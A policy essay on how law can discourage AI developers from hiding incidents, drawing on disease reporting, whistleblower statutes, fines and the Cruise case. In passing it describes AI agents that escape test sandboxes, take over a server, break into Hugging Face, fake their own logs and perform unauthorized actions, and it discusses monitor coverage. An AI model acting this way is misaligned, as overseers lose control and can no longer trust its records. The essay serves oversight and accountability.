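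After SARS, China built an online system through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to national authorities. The New York Times reported in *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed.* (2020) that, early in the COVID-19 outbreak, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local officials, who withheld information. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, had not used the system, and nothing protected him when he warned colleagues privately. An AI company's internal hotline could fail in the same way if executives decide what to report outside the company and employees who tell anyone else risk being fired.

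### How many outbreaks do outsiders report?

*Hot spots in a wired world* (Heymann and Rodier, 2001) reports that WHO verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001, and that a Canadian system that scans news reports had picked up 56% of them first. A news story can start with an official statement, so the 56% is not the share of outbreaks that governments were hiding. The comparable figure for animal disease is 12 to 22%, the share of immediate notifications that followed WOAH's own searches.

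Outsiders contribute less where the main reporters have little to lose by reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Employees of the regulator's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Wei and Heim also cite an emergency-room study in which healthcare providers identified most new incidents, while patients, families and hospital risk managers identified some.

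Good figures for individual farms are scarce, and none of these percentages counts events that nobody reported.

### What AI employees may report

AI employees in California and people who work with AI providers in Europe have some legal protection. A federal bill would add more.

| Route | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, court order, attorney's fees |
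| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit; fine of up to $10,000 |
| EU AI Office tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office | National laws under the EU Whistleblower Directive |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A breach of federal law; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Attorney general, regulators, police, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

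SB 53 also requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who files a report monthly updates. According to the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. This quarterly review could have helped at OpenAI, whose leaders said they had not understood the warnings of May and June, but it might have come after the break-in.

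An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show only that reporting was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same if the employee had not reported. This matters because employers rarely give whistleblowing as the reason for a dismissal. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

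The $10,000 fine is too small to deter a large developer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* contrasts it with the $1 million maximum for other breaches of SB 53. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more than the fine, but the employee has to bring it.

Europe's tool is better designed for people who fear being identified. It accepts anonymous reports with documents in any EU language, and the AI Office can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's identity (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), but even three months is a long time if an agent is still active in another company's systems.

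Legal protection against retaliation began to apply automatically to reports about the AI Act only on August 2, 2026. Before then, people who reported relied mainly on confidentiality. An engineer in San Francisco who works for a provider should be able to use the tool, but European employment law would probably do little to help her if her employer fired her.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not become law by August 2026. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, who had introduced it in 2025, offered nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This was its best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass the defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in September. Until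 Congress acts, employees have to rely mainly on state law.

### Dangerous but lawful

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell California in early July that agents had taken control of a server and that the company was about to resume testing. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the takeover, so the engineer couldn't have claimed that its silence was illegal. To report the danger itself, she would have needed to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could cross SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short, whereas New York's general whistleblower law can cover significant harm to one person.

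The definition of a covered employee is also unclear. LawAI thinks it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. An engineer would have to guess which reading a court would choose.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so any employee can report a breach. If OpenAI's framework included the continuous monitoring that California says it neglected, an engineer on any team could have reported the lapse in July with legal protection, even though nobody had been hurt. But this protection depends on what the framework commits the company to do, so a developer can reduce it by making fewer commitments.

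The federal bill would cover more, because it has no threshold of 50 deaths. Its standard, a "substantial and specific danger", has been in federal whistleblower law for decades, so courts know how to interpret it. However, the bill protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want it strengthened. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they argue that an employer could point to almost any response as a defence. The July incident suggests that they are right about the wording, since OpenAI could have pointed to its repair of the server before it restarted the tests.

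The bill also covers breaches of federal law but not state law, even though most of the AI safety rules in force are state rules. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 to California would therefore have to rely on California's protections.

### The people who are left out

The California legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to see a near miss. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

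The federal bill would protect independent contractors but not everyone who tests models. For example, a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation may test a developer's model before release under an unpaid partnership between the two organisations. Her employer is the evaluator, so the bill would probably not protect her if she reported the developer. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would include unpaid testers and be simpler than arguing over who counts as a contractor.

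Employees who go to the press have less protection than those who go to the government. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The EU directive protects it in limited cases, including when authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. A rule like that would have mattered more in Li's case than a hotline, because local officials were part of the problem.

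### Agreements that buy silence

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

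Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

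SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing such a contract against someone who has already reported. That may not help an employee who is still deciding whether to report, because the contract can frighten someone who doesn't know it is unenforceable. The SEC's rule goes further and prohibits imposing such an agreement, even if nobody tries to report anything. One case under that rule ended in an $18 million penalty.

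Equity gives AI companies more leverage over employees than salary does. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often wait for the company to arrange a sale, and the company can decide who takes part. Double back pay would not make up for losing millions of dollars in shares. Sayidali and colleagues propose one sentence that would explicitly define clawing back equity as retaliation. It should also cover excluding employees from share sales, which can make their shares almost worthless to them even if they keep them.

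### Outsiders who could report

Victims have the most obvious reason to report, but they may know little about what happened to them. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the break-in and used AI to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A small business might not have the logs or staff to do that. Developers could help by giving verified victims access to models that will analyse attack data.

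In Europe, any person or company can complain to the AI Office about breaches within its remit. Companies that build on general-purpose models have a separate channel for failures in incident reporting and cybersecurity, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. They can't use it anonymously, though, and may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

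Cloud providers are in some ways like the laboratories in disease reporting, because they can see which rented machine contacted which address without knowing why a developer was running a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used many short-lived sandboxes and ran their operation partly through public services, so several hosting companies may have had parts of the record. A 2023 GovAI proposal would require cloud providers to know who their largest AI customers are, as banks must know theirs. A duty to report could build on that, but it should be limited to a few clear signs, such as an attack coming from a machine rented by a frontier developer. Otherwise, providers would have to read their customers' private work. Some developers also own their data centres, and others are among their cloud provider's biggest customers, which gives the provider the same conflict of interest as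 a vet who depends on a farmer's business.

Auditors will soon have better access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. But a company that picks and pays its auditor can also replace it, so access alone may not produce many reports. American financial law partly addresses this problem. If an auditor tells a public company's board about serious illegal acts and the company doesn't inform the SEC within one business day, the auditor must do so itself. Private parties can't sue the auditor over the report's contents. A similar rule for AI would need to cover serious control incidents as well as illegal acts. Otherwise, an auditor who saw something like the July server takeover would not have to report it.

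Government evaluators have no commercial reason to protect a developer. In August 2026, British government researchers reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during cyber tests that involved real external systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The researchers ran those tests themselves, so they also had something to lose by reporting. Any reporting duty should therefore apply to whoever operates the agent, including a government.

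The SAFE AI Act, a bill now before Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations. An evaluator working inside a company could notice an event that the company hasn't recorded as an incident, much as the vet in Essex noticed the blisters. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

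Independent researchers have the least protection. A developer can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of service. A right to report findings to a regulator would help if the developer couldn't cut off researchers' access for using it. The developer would still need to be able to suspend someone who was misusing a model.

### Whose agent was it?

A victim can't report a developer it can't identify. If OpenAI's agents had left no server name or other trace at Hugging Face, then even with a duty to report, Hugging Face could only have reported an unknown attacker. In the earlier example, the extra chance of exposure would then have been close to zero instead of 10%.

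To trace an agent, someone has to compare the victim's records with those of the developer or its cloud provider. The victim's records have to show when the agent arrived, which internet address it used and which credentials it presented. The developer's or cloud provider's records have to show which test was using that address at that moment. In 2001, officials could trace infected pigs to Northumberland because they could find out which farms had supplied the slaughterhouse.

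Each agent could carry a digitally signed label with the developer's name and a number for the test. This would be a simple way to get the more reliable attribution that GovAI wants. A victim could send the label to a regulator, and the developer would have to look up the number. The signature would stop an attacker from framing a rival developer with a forged label.

An agent that fakes its own logs, as OpenAI's did, might also drop its label. The developer should also record traffic where it leaves the company's network, in a system the agents can't change. Even that would miss an agent that had moved to someone else's computers, as some of OpenAI's did. No label can fully replace the records kept by victims and hosting companies, so the law has to make sure these records survive long enough for someone to compare them.

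### False reports, leaked secrets and lost trust

Employees will sometimes be wrong. Li mistook a dangerous new infection for SARS, but he was right that doctors needed to protect themselves. A law that protected only accurate reports would not have covered him. "Reasonable cause to believe" is a better standard, although it still allows an employee to present a disagreement about strategy as a danger to the public. A regulator can limit the time spent on weak reports by checking the logs before it opens a full investigation. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on employee reports, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). These figures should give a first idea of how many reports there are.

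SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore have no legal claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates. Identifying them might not be difficult if only a few people can use the channel.

Companies also worry that a report could reveal a training method to rivals or an unfixed software flaw to hackers. That risk justifies sending reports to a secure government channel first, but it doesn't justify banning them. Federal trade-secret law already protects people who confidentially give a secret to the government solely to report a suspected violation of law. It offers no such immunity for reporting a danger that breaks no law, so Congress would need to extend it. California should also require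 its external reporting channels to keep reports confidential, since LawAI notes that they have no such requirement.

The effect on trust inside a company is harder to judge. If any engineer might go to the attorney general, managers may show incident data to fewer people, and staff may write less frankly to one another. That would make incidents harder to find. But the SEC has reported that most of the insiders who received its whistleblower awards had first raised the problem within their companies. Those are only the successful cases, but they suggest that people often go outside because nobody inside acted. SB 53 may also encourage some openness, because employees can report a developer for failing to file a required incident report, which gives the developer a reason to tell them when it has filed one.

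Requiring employees to report incidents would strain trust more than allowing them to. If every employee had to report, colleagues might avoid discussing a suspicion until they were sure of it. It would be better to give employees a protected right to report and put the duty on auditors and government evaluators, whose role the developer's staff would understand from the start.

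## Can the law punish concealment without punishing the incident?

Every extra person who can report makes exposure more likely, but exposure deters a developer from concealing an incident only if being caught is worse for the developer than reporting would have been. A penalty for concealment, F in the reporting inequality, makes being caught worse. Animal-health law punishes concealment without punishing the outbreak. A British farmer whose cattle catch foot-and-mouth has committed no offence and normally receives compensation for the animals that officials slaughter, but it is illegal to recognise the disease and tell nobody.

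### Bobby Waugh's nine convictions

Bobby Waugh ran the Northumberland pig farm that officials traced at the start of Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. The county council prosecuted him, and a judge gave verdicts on 15 charges in May 2002. BBC News' *Farmer kept quiet about disease* (2002) lists them:

| Charge | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to notify the authorities of the disease | 5 | 0 |
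| Causing unnecessary suffering to pigs | 2 | 2 |
| Feeding unprocessed waste to pigs | 1 | 0 |
| Bringing unprocessed waste onto the farm | 0 | 1 |
| Failing to dispose of animal by-products properly | 1 | 3 |

Nobody charged Waugh with having infected pigs or with causing the epidemic. At sentencing, the judge told him, "You are not to be a scapegoat for what happened after" (Herbert 2002, *Pig farmer is tagged for failure to report foot-and-mouth*). Waugh got a three-month night-time curfew with an electronic tag, a 15-year ban on keeping farm animals, and an order to pay £10,000 towards the prosecution's costs. Herbert presents the curfew as the punishment for not reporting, but the judge also said he could have jailed Waugh for cruelty. Other farmers would have struggled to tell how much of the punishment was for hiding the disease.

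Waugh said he didn't know his pigs had foot-and-mouth. Vets found that 80% of them had it, and the prosecution argued that he should have spotted the symptoms. Under Britain's Animal Health Act 1981, a court presumes that the person in charge of a diseased animal knew about the disease, unless they show that they didn't know and couldn't have found out with reasonable diligence.

The feeding charge addressed a different failure. Feeding pigs unprocessed kitchen waste can give them foot-and-mouth, and officials had warned Waugh about the risk in 1998. When a vet and a council officer inspected the farm in December 2000, the officer wanted firmer action but the vet preferred to raise the matter informally, according to The Independent's *Farmer found guilty of failing to report foot-and-mouth*. Better enforcement of the feeding rules might have prevented the outbreak that Waugh failed to report,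 so a penalty for concealment can't replace rules about care.

The International Health Regulations carry no fines, so governments that hide an outbreak face no comparable penalty. But if a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess an event and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries, which makes concealment more likely to be exposed.

### What happens when the event itself costs money

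Suppose a regulator fines a developer an amount E for the incident itself, however the incident comes to light. A developer that reports pays E for certain, while one that hides the incident pays only if someone exposes it. The developer now reports if

L + M + E − B < p(D + E + F)

The fine adds E to the cost of reporting but only p × E to the expected cost of hiding. To leave the developer's decision where it was, the concealment penalty has to rise by

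E × (1 − p)/p

A $50 million fine for the incident requires adding $200 million to the concealment penalty if the chance of exposure is 20%, and $2.45 billion if the chance is 2%.

American hospitals already work under penalties of this kind. According to *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality*, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for certain conditions that patients develop in hospital on October 1, 2008. These include infections from catheters and severe bedsores. Since October 2014, Medicare has also cut payments to the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals.

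The 2008 change does not seem to have reduced infections. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Grace Lee and colleagues, 2012) compared infection rates in 398 hospitals before and after the change, using infection surveillance data instead of bills. After adjusting for existing trends, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one was 1.00 for bloodstream infections from central lines and 1.03 for urinary infections from catheters. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and neither result differed significantly from that.

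Records of pressure ulcers are harder to interpret. *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* examined Medicare claims for about 14.5 to 15 million patients a year. Between 2010 and 2014, severe ulcers stayed at 0.15% of patients, while milder ulcers and those with no recorded severity rose from 0.57% to 0.88%. Federal agencies were announcing a dramatic fall in ulcers of all kinds at the time. The rise could have come from hospitals recording severe ulcers as milder or omitting the severity, which they had a financial reason to do, or from nurses checking patients' skin more carefully. The data also begin after Medicare stopped paying in 2008, so they can't show what changed that year.

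The effects of the later penalties are equally uncertain. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* compared quarterly infection rates at hospitals that treat many poor patients with those at other hospitals, and found no significant difference in how the rates changed when the penalties began. But the estimates were very imprecise. For infections after colon surgery, the data were consistent with anything from about half to seven times the odds in one group relative to the other. The comparison can't show whether the penalties reduced infections overall. The model also had to account for new official definitions of an infection, which can change the count without changing how many patients fall ill.

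Better testing can cost a hospital money. *Non-Culture Diagnostics for Invasive Candidiasis* warns that newer tests for a dangerous fungal infection can find cases that blood cultures miss, which could raise a hospital's reported infections. If cultures find ten infections and the new test finds five more, the hospital's count rises by half, though its patients are no sicker. It may then fall into the worst quarter of hospitals and lose income. An AI developer that bought a better monitor would face the same problem if regulators fined it for each incident.

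*Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a debate on whether to penalise more kinds of infection, credits the penalties with pushing hospitals to build strong prevention programmes. Still, these studies offer little evidence that the penalties reduced actual infections, and only suggestive evidence that hospitals changed their records.

### What the AI laws can fine

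All three American state laws set penalties for failing to report an incident, separate from any penalties for the incident itself. The European rules do too, but they also penalise much else.

| Law | What a developer can be fined for | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An incident report that is missing or late; a false or misleading safety statement; breaking its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
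| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315, main duties from 2028 | The same, and skipping the yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Any intentional or negligent breach of the rules for general-purpose models; incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

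The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* both tie the amount to the severity of the violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but these sections set no fine for failing to do so.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. New York's fines were originally ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced amounts "modest".

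Even New York's original fines would have made little difference in the earlier invented example, where reporting costs $200 million, exposure costs $300 million before any fine, and the chance of exposure is 20%.

| Concealment penalty | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a first violation in any of the three states) | $60.2 million | Hide |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | $60.6 million | Hide |
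| $30 million (New York's original maximum) | $66 million | Hide |
| $1.5 billion (3% of a $50 billion turnover) | $360 million | Report |

Only the maximum European fine makes reporting worthwhile, and only if the chance of exposure is above about 11%. At 2%, as for an event that never left a test environment, even a $1.5 billion fine adds only $30 million to the expected cost of hiding it. The European Commission may also fine far less than the maximum, since *Article 101* requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and to keep the fine proportionate.

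Another weakness of the European fine is that the same 3% ceiling applies to a developer that hid an incident and one that reported it but had inadequate safeguards, so a candid report could lead to a large fine. The Commission could reduce this problem by announcing in advance how much it would reduce the fine for a prompt, complete report. It already does this for cartels, where the first member to come forward can escape the fine entirely.

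According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a general-purpose model developer that misleads the Commission can be fined up to 3% of turnover, while a company that misleads national authorities can be fined up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

American states impose no penalty for hiding an incident that the law didn't require a company to report. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI could not have been fined under the reporting rule for not disclosing it. Raising the maximum fine would not change that unless the state also widened its definition of a reportable incident.

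None of the three state laws raises the fine for each day an incident report is late. A developer that has missed the deadline therefore gains little by reporting a week late instead of a year late, except perhaps a lower fine for a less severe violation. For hazardous substance spills, under *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 78680*, someone who fails to file a required written report can owe up to $25,000 for each day the substance remains, and filing the report stops further violations from accruing. After 40 days, the penalty could reach $1 million, the maximum under SB 53. A daily fine for unreported AI incidents would give a late developer a reason to report immediately, as long as the count began when the developer discovered the incident.

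The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as one chamber passed it, has a daily penalty, but it applies to paperwork. A large developer can owe $1,000 a day for failing to register its name, owners and contacts with the state.

### Cruise's incomplete account

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how regulators can penalise a misleading report separately from a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging.

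The company paid $1.5 million to that regulator for its incomplete reports. It paid another $500,000 in a criminal case after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It also paid $112,500 to a California regulator for withholding information. None of these payments was a punishment for hitting the pedestrian.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. California's motor vehicle agency did Cruise much more damage when it suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The suspension punished the incident and the concealment together, and nobody can tell how long it would have lasted if Cruise had been open from the start. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

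American frontier developers hold no comparable permit that a regulator could suspend. If a state required a licence to train frontier models, it could suspend the licence only when a developer lied about an incident or endangered the public, and specify which reason applied.

A law against false reports also has to cover omissions, since Cruise's account misled officials by ending too early. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its own framework. An incident report with a similar omission might fall outside that ban, although the state could argue that an incomplete report doesn't meet the law's reporting requirement.

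### When it pays not to look

A penalty for hiding known incidents gives people a reason not to find out. American horse owners have a similar reason not to test for equine infectious anaemia, an incurable viral disease. An owner whose horse tests positive must usually have it put down or keep it in quarantine for life, at least 200 yards from other horses. States require a negative test for travel and most shows, but the owner of a horse that stays at home can often avoid testing. Some owners skip the test because of its cost or because it never occurs to them, and nobody knows how many skip it because they fear the result.

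Suppose an AI developer faces the same choice. Monitoring costs $5 million a year, and there is a 10% chance of an incident that it would catch. The concealment penalty is high enough to make the developer report anything it finds, at a cost of $200 million. The expected cost of monitoring is then 5 + 0.1 × 200, or $25 million. If the developer doesn't monitor, the chance of an incident is still 10%, and there is a 20% chance that someone else would expose it, at a cost of $300 million. The expected cost of not monitoring is 0.1 × 0.2 × 300, or $6 million.

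Raising the concealment penalty doesn't close that $19 million gap, because the penalty never applies to a developer that didn't know about the incident. Real monitoring also helps a developer stop an incident early and improve its models, so the gap may be smaller. The law can close it by fining developers that don't monitor. An auditor can check every year whether the monitors were running, which is easier than finding hidden incidents. The fine has to be just over $19 million if the audit always catches a failure to monitor, or just over $190 million if it catches one in ten.

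Illinois will require such an audit from 2028. In the version that one chamber passed, the auditor must get all reasonably necessary materials, can have no financial interest in the developer, and can't receive a fee that depends on the findings. The fine for skipping the audit is $1 million at first, far below the $19 million in the example. The audit also checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer could pass by promising little monitoring. A law could instead set a minimum level of monitoring. At the 20% coverage OpenAI had in two of its cases, an event confined to one randomly chosen sample had an 80% chance of going unmonitored.

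A monitoring duty achieves little if the developer deletes the results. The data-preservation rules that GovAI recommends would have to require developers to keep logs for longer than incidents usually take to be discovered. Anthropic's false tip to the police went undetected for up to 12 weeks, so a 90-day limit would have left investigators only a few days, while a one-year limit would give them a reasonable margin. If a developer lost logs that it had a duty to keep, a regulator could presume that they would have revealed the incident. American courts already allow a similar presumption against a party that intentionally destroys electronic evidence. Logs may contain users' private conversations, so the rules should limit who can read them and focus on what agents did.

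The law can also require a developer to report what it should have known, as Britain does for sick animals. The European fine covers both negligent and intentional breaches, and the reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois, which can start from a "reasonable belief", have a similar effect.

Deciding what someone should have known is difficult when most alarms are false. Hennessy gives the standard formula for a farmer who sees a possible sign of disease. If a share r of animals is sick and the sign is right with probability q, whether or not the animal is sick, the chance that an animal showing the sign is sick is

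rq / (rq + (1 − r)(1 − q))

Suppose that AI agents escape in 1% of tests and a monitor is right 90% of the time. After one alert, the chance that an agent has escaped is only about 8%. A second independent alert raises it to 45%, and a third to 88%. A developer that ignored one alert may have acted reasonably, but one that ignored three should have known that an escape was likely. Real alerts often share a cause, so they add less evidence than these figures suggest. It makes sense for the law to require developers to investigate even a single alert, and to penalise those that don't.

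Hennessy is sceptical of punishing farmers for not reporting, because a farmer may only suspect a disease and other farms may have caught it at almost the same time. Timing is less of a problem for AI, since good logs can record when each of a developer's agents acted. But a developer may also have only a suspicion, and after a break-in, earlier alerts look like obvious warnings. Listing in advance the signs that developers must investigate would protect them from being judged entirely by what happened later.

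### What is California suing OpenAI for?

Neither the unfair competition claim nor the public nuisance claim against OpenAI rests on SB 53. In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face break-in foreseeable and treats it mainly as evidence of a wider failure. He summed up the duty as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

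We can see what the suit targets by changing one fact at a time and asking how much of the suit would be left.

| Changed fact | Unsafe testing as a public nuisance | Misleading statements about safeguards | Complaint that OpenAI withheld details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave the state every detail it asked for | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| OpenAI had promised nothing about its testing | Remains | Much weaker | Remains |
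| The safeguards were just as weak, but no agent ever escaped | Weaker | Remains, if anyone found out | Disappears |

The suit is therefore mostly about OpenAI's safeguards and what it said about them. The nuisance claim concerns a continuing danger to the public, which even a completely candid developer could create. The claim about misleading statements does punish a kind of concealment, but it concerns assurances OpenAI gave before the break-in, such as claims of strong monitoring and secure sandboxes. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement likely to deceive the public can be unlawful even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

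Of the allegations against OpenAI, its alleged refusal to give details comes closest to hiding incidents. Full cooperation would have removed only that part of the case, so other developers might conclude that being open with California benefits them little. The court could change that impression without a new law. When judges set penalties for unfair competition, they can weigh how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, along with other relevant circumstances. A judge who finds against OpenAI could set a lower penalty for failures the company disclosed voluntarily and a higher one for those it withheld, and explain the difference in the ruling.

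California could also charge concealment separately, as the council did with Waugh's five counts. To do so, it would need a reporting duty that covers incidents like the break-in. Without one, prosecutors have to use general laws against deception and public danger, which were not written to distinguish an incident from its cover-up.

### Why developers should stay liable for harm

If the law punished only concealment, a developer could run careless tests, report each accident promptly and leave the victims to pay for the damage. Suppose a stronger sandbox costs $10 million and cuts the chance of $100 million in harm to other companies from 30% to 10%, saving them $20 million on average. A developer that had to pay for the harm would build the sandbox, but it would have no financial reason to do so if it faced only a penalty for concealment.

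Liability for harm, like a fine for the incident, makes reporting more expensive, but it also compensates victims, which a fine paid to the state doesn't. It depends, however, on victims finding out who harmed them. If the developer in this example plans to hide any harm and victims trace it only 20% of the time, the sandbox saves just $4 million in expected claims and is no longer worth building. A strong concealment penalty therefore makes ordinary liability harder to escape.

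The state AI laws mostly leave ordinary liability in place. Private parties can't sue for breaches of the New York and Illinois AI acts. In California, only the attorney general can seek fines, but the law has no equally explicit ban on private suits, according to Wilson Sonsini. Under the version of the Illinois bill that one chamber passed, rights and remedies in existing law are not limited, so a company hacked by an AI agent could still sue for negligence. Under New York's act, a developer can argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

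Legislatures could make two changes to stop liability rules from encouraging developers to hide incidents. The time limit for a victim's claim should start only when the victim learns what happened and which developer was responsible, so that a developer can't avoid a claim by hiding the incident until the time limit passes. And when a developer reports promptly, a regulator could reduce the fine it imposes for weak safeguards without reducing the victims' compensation.
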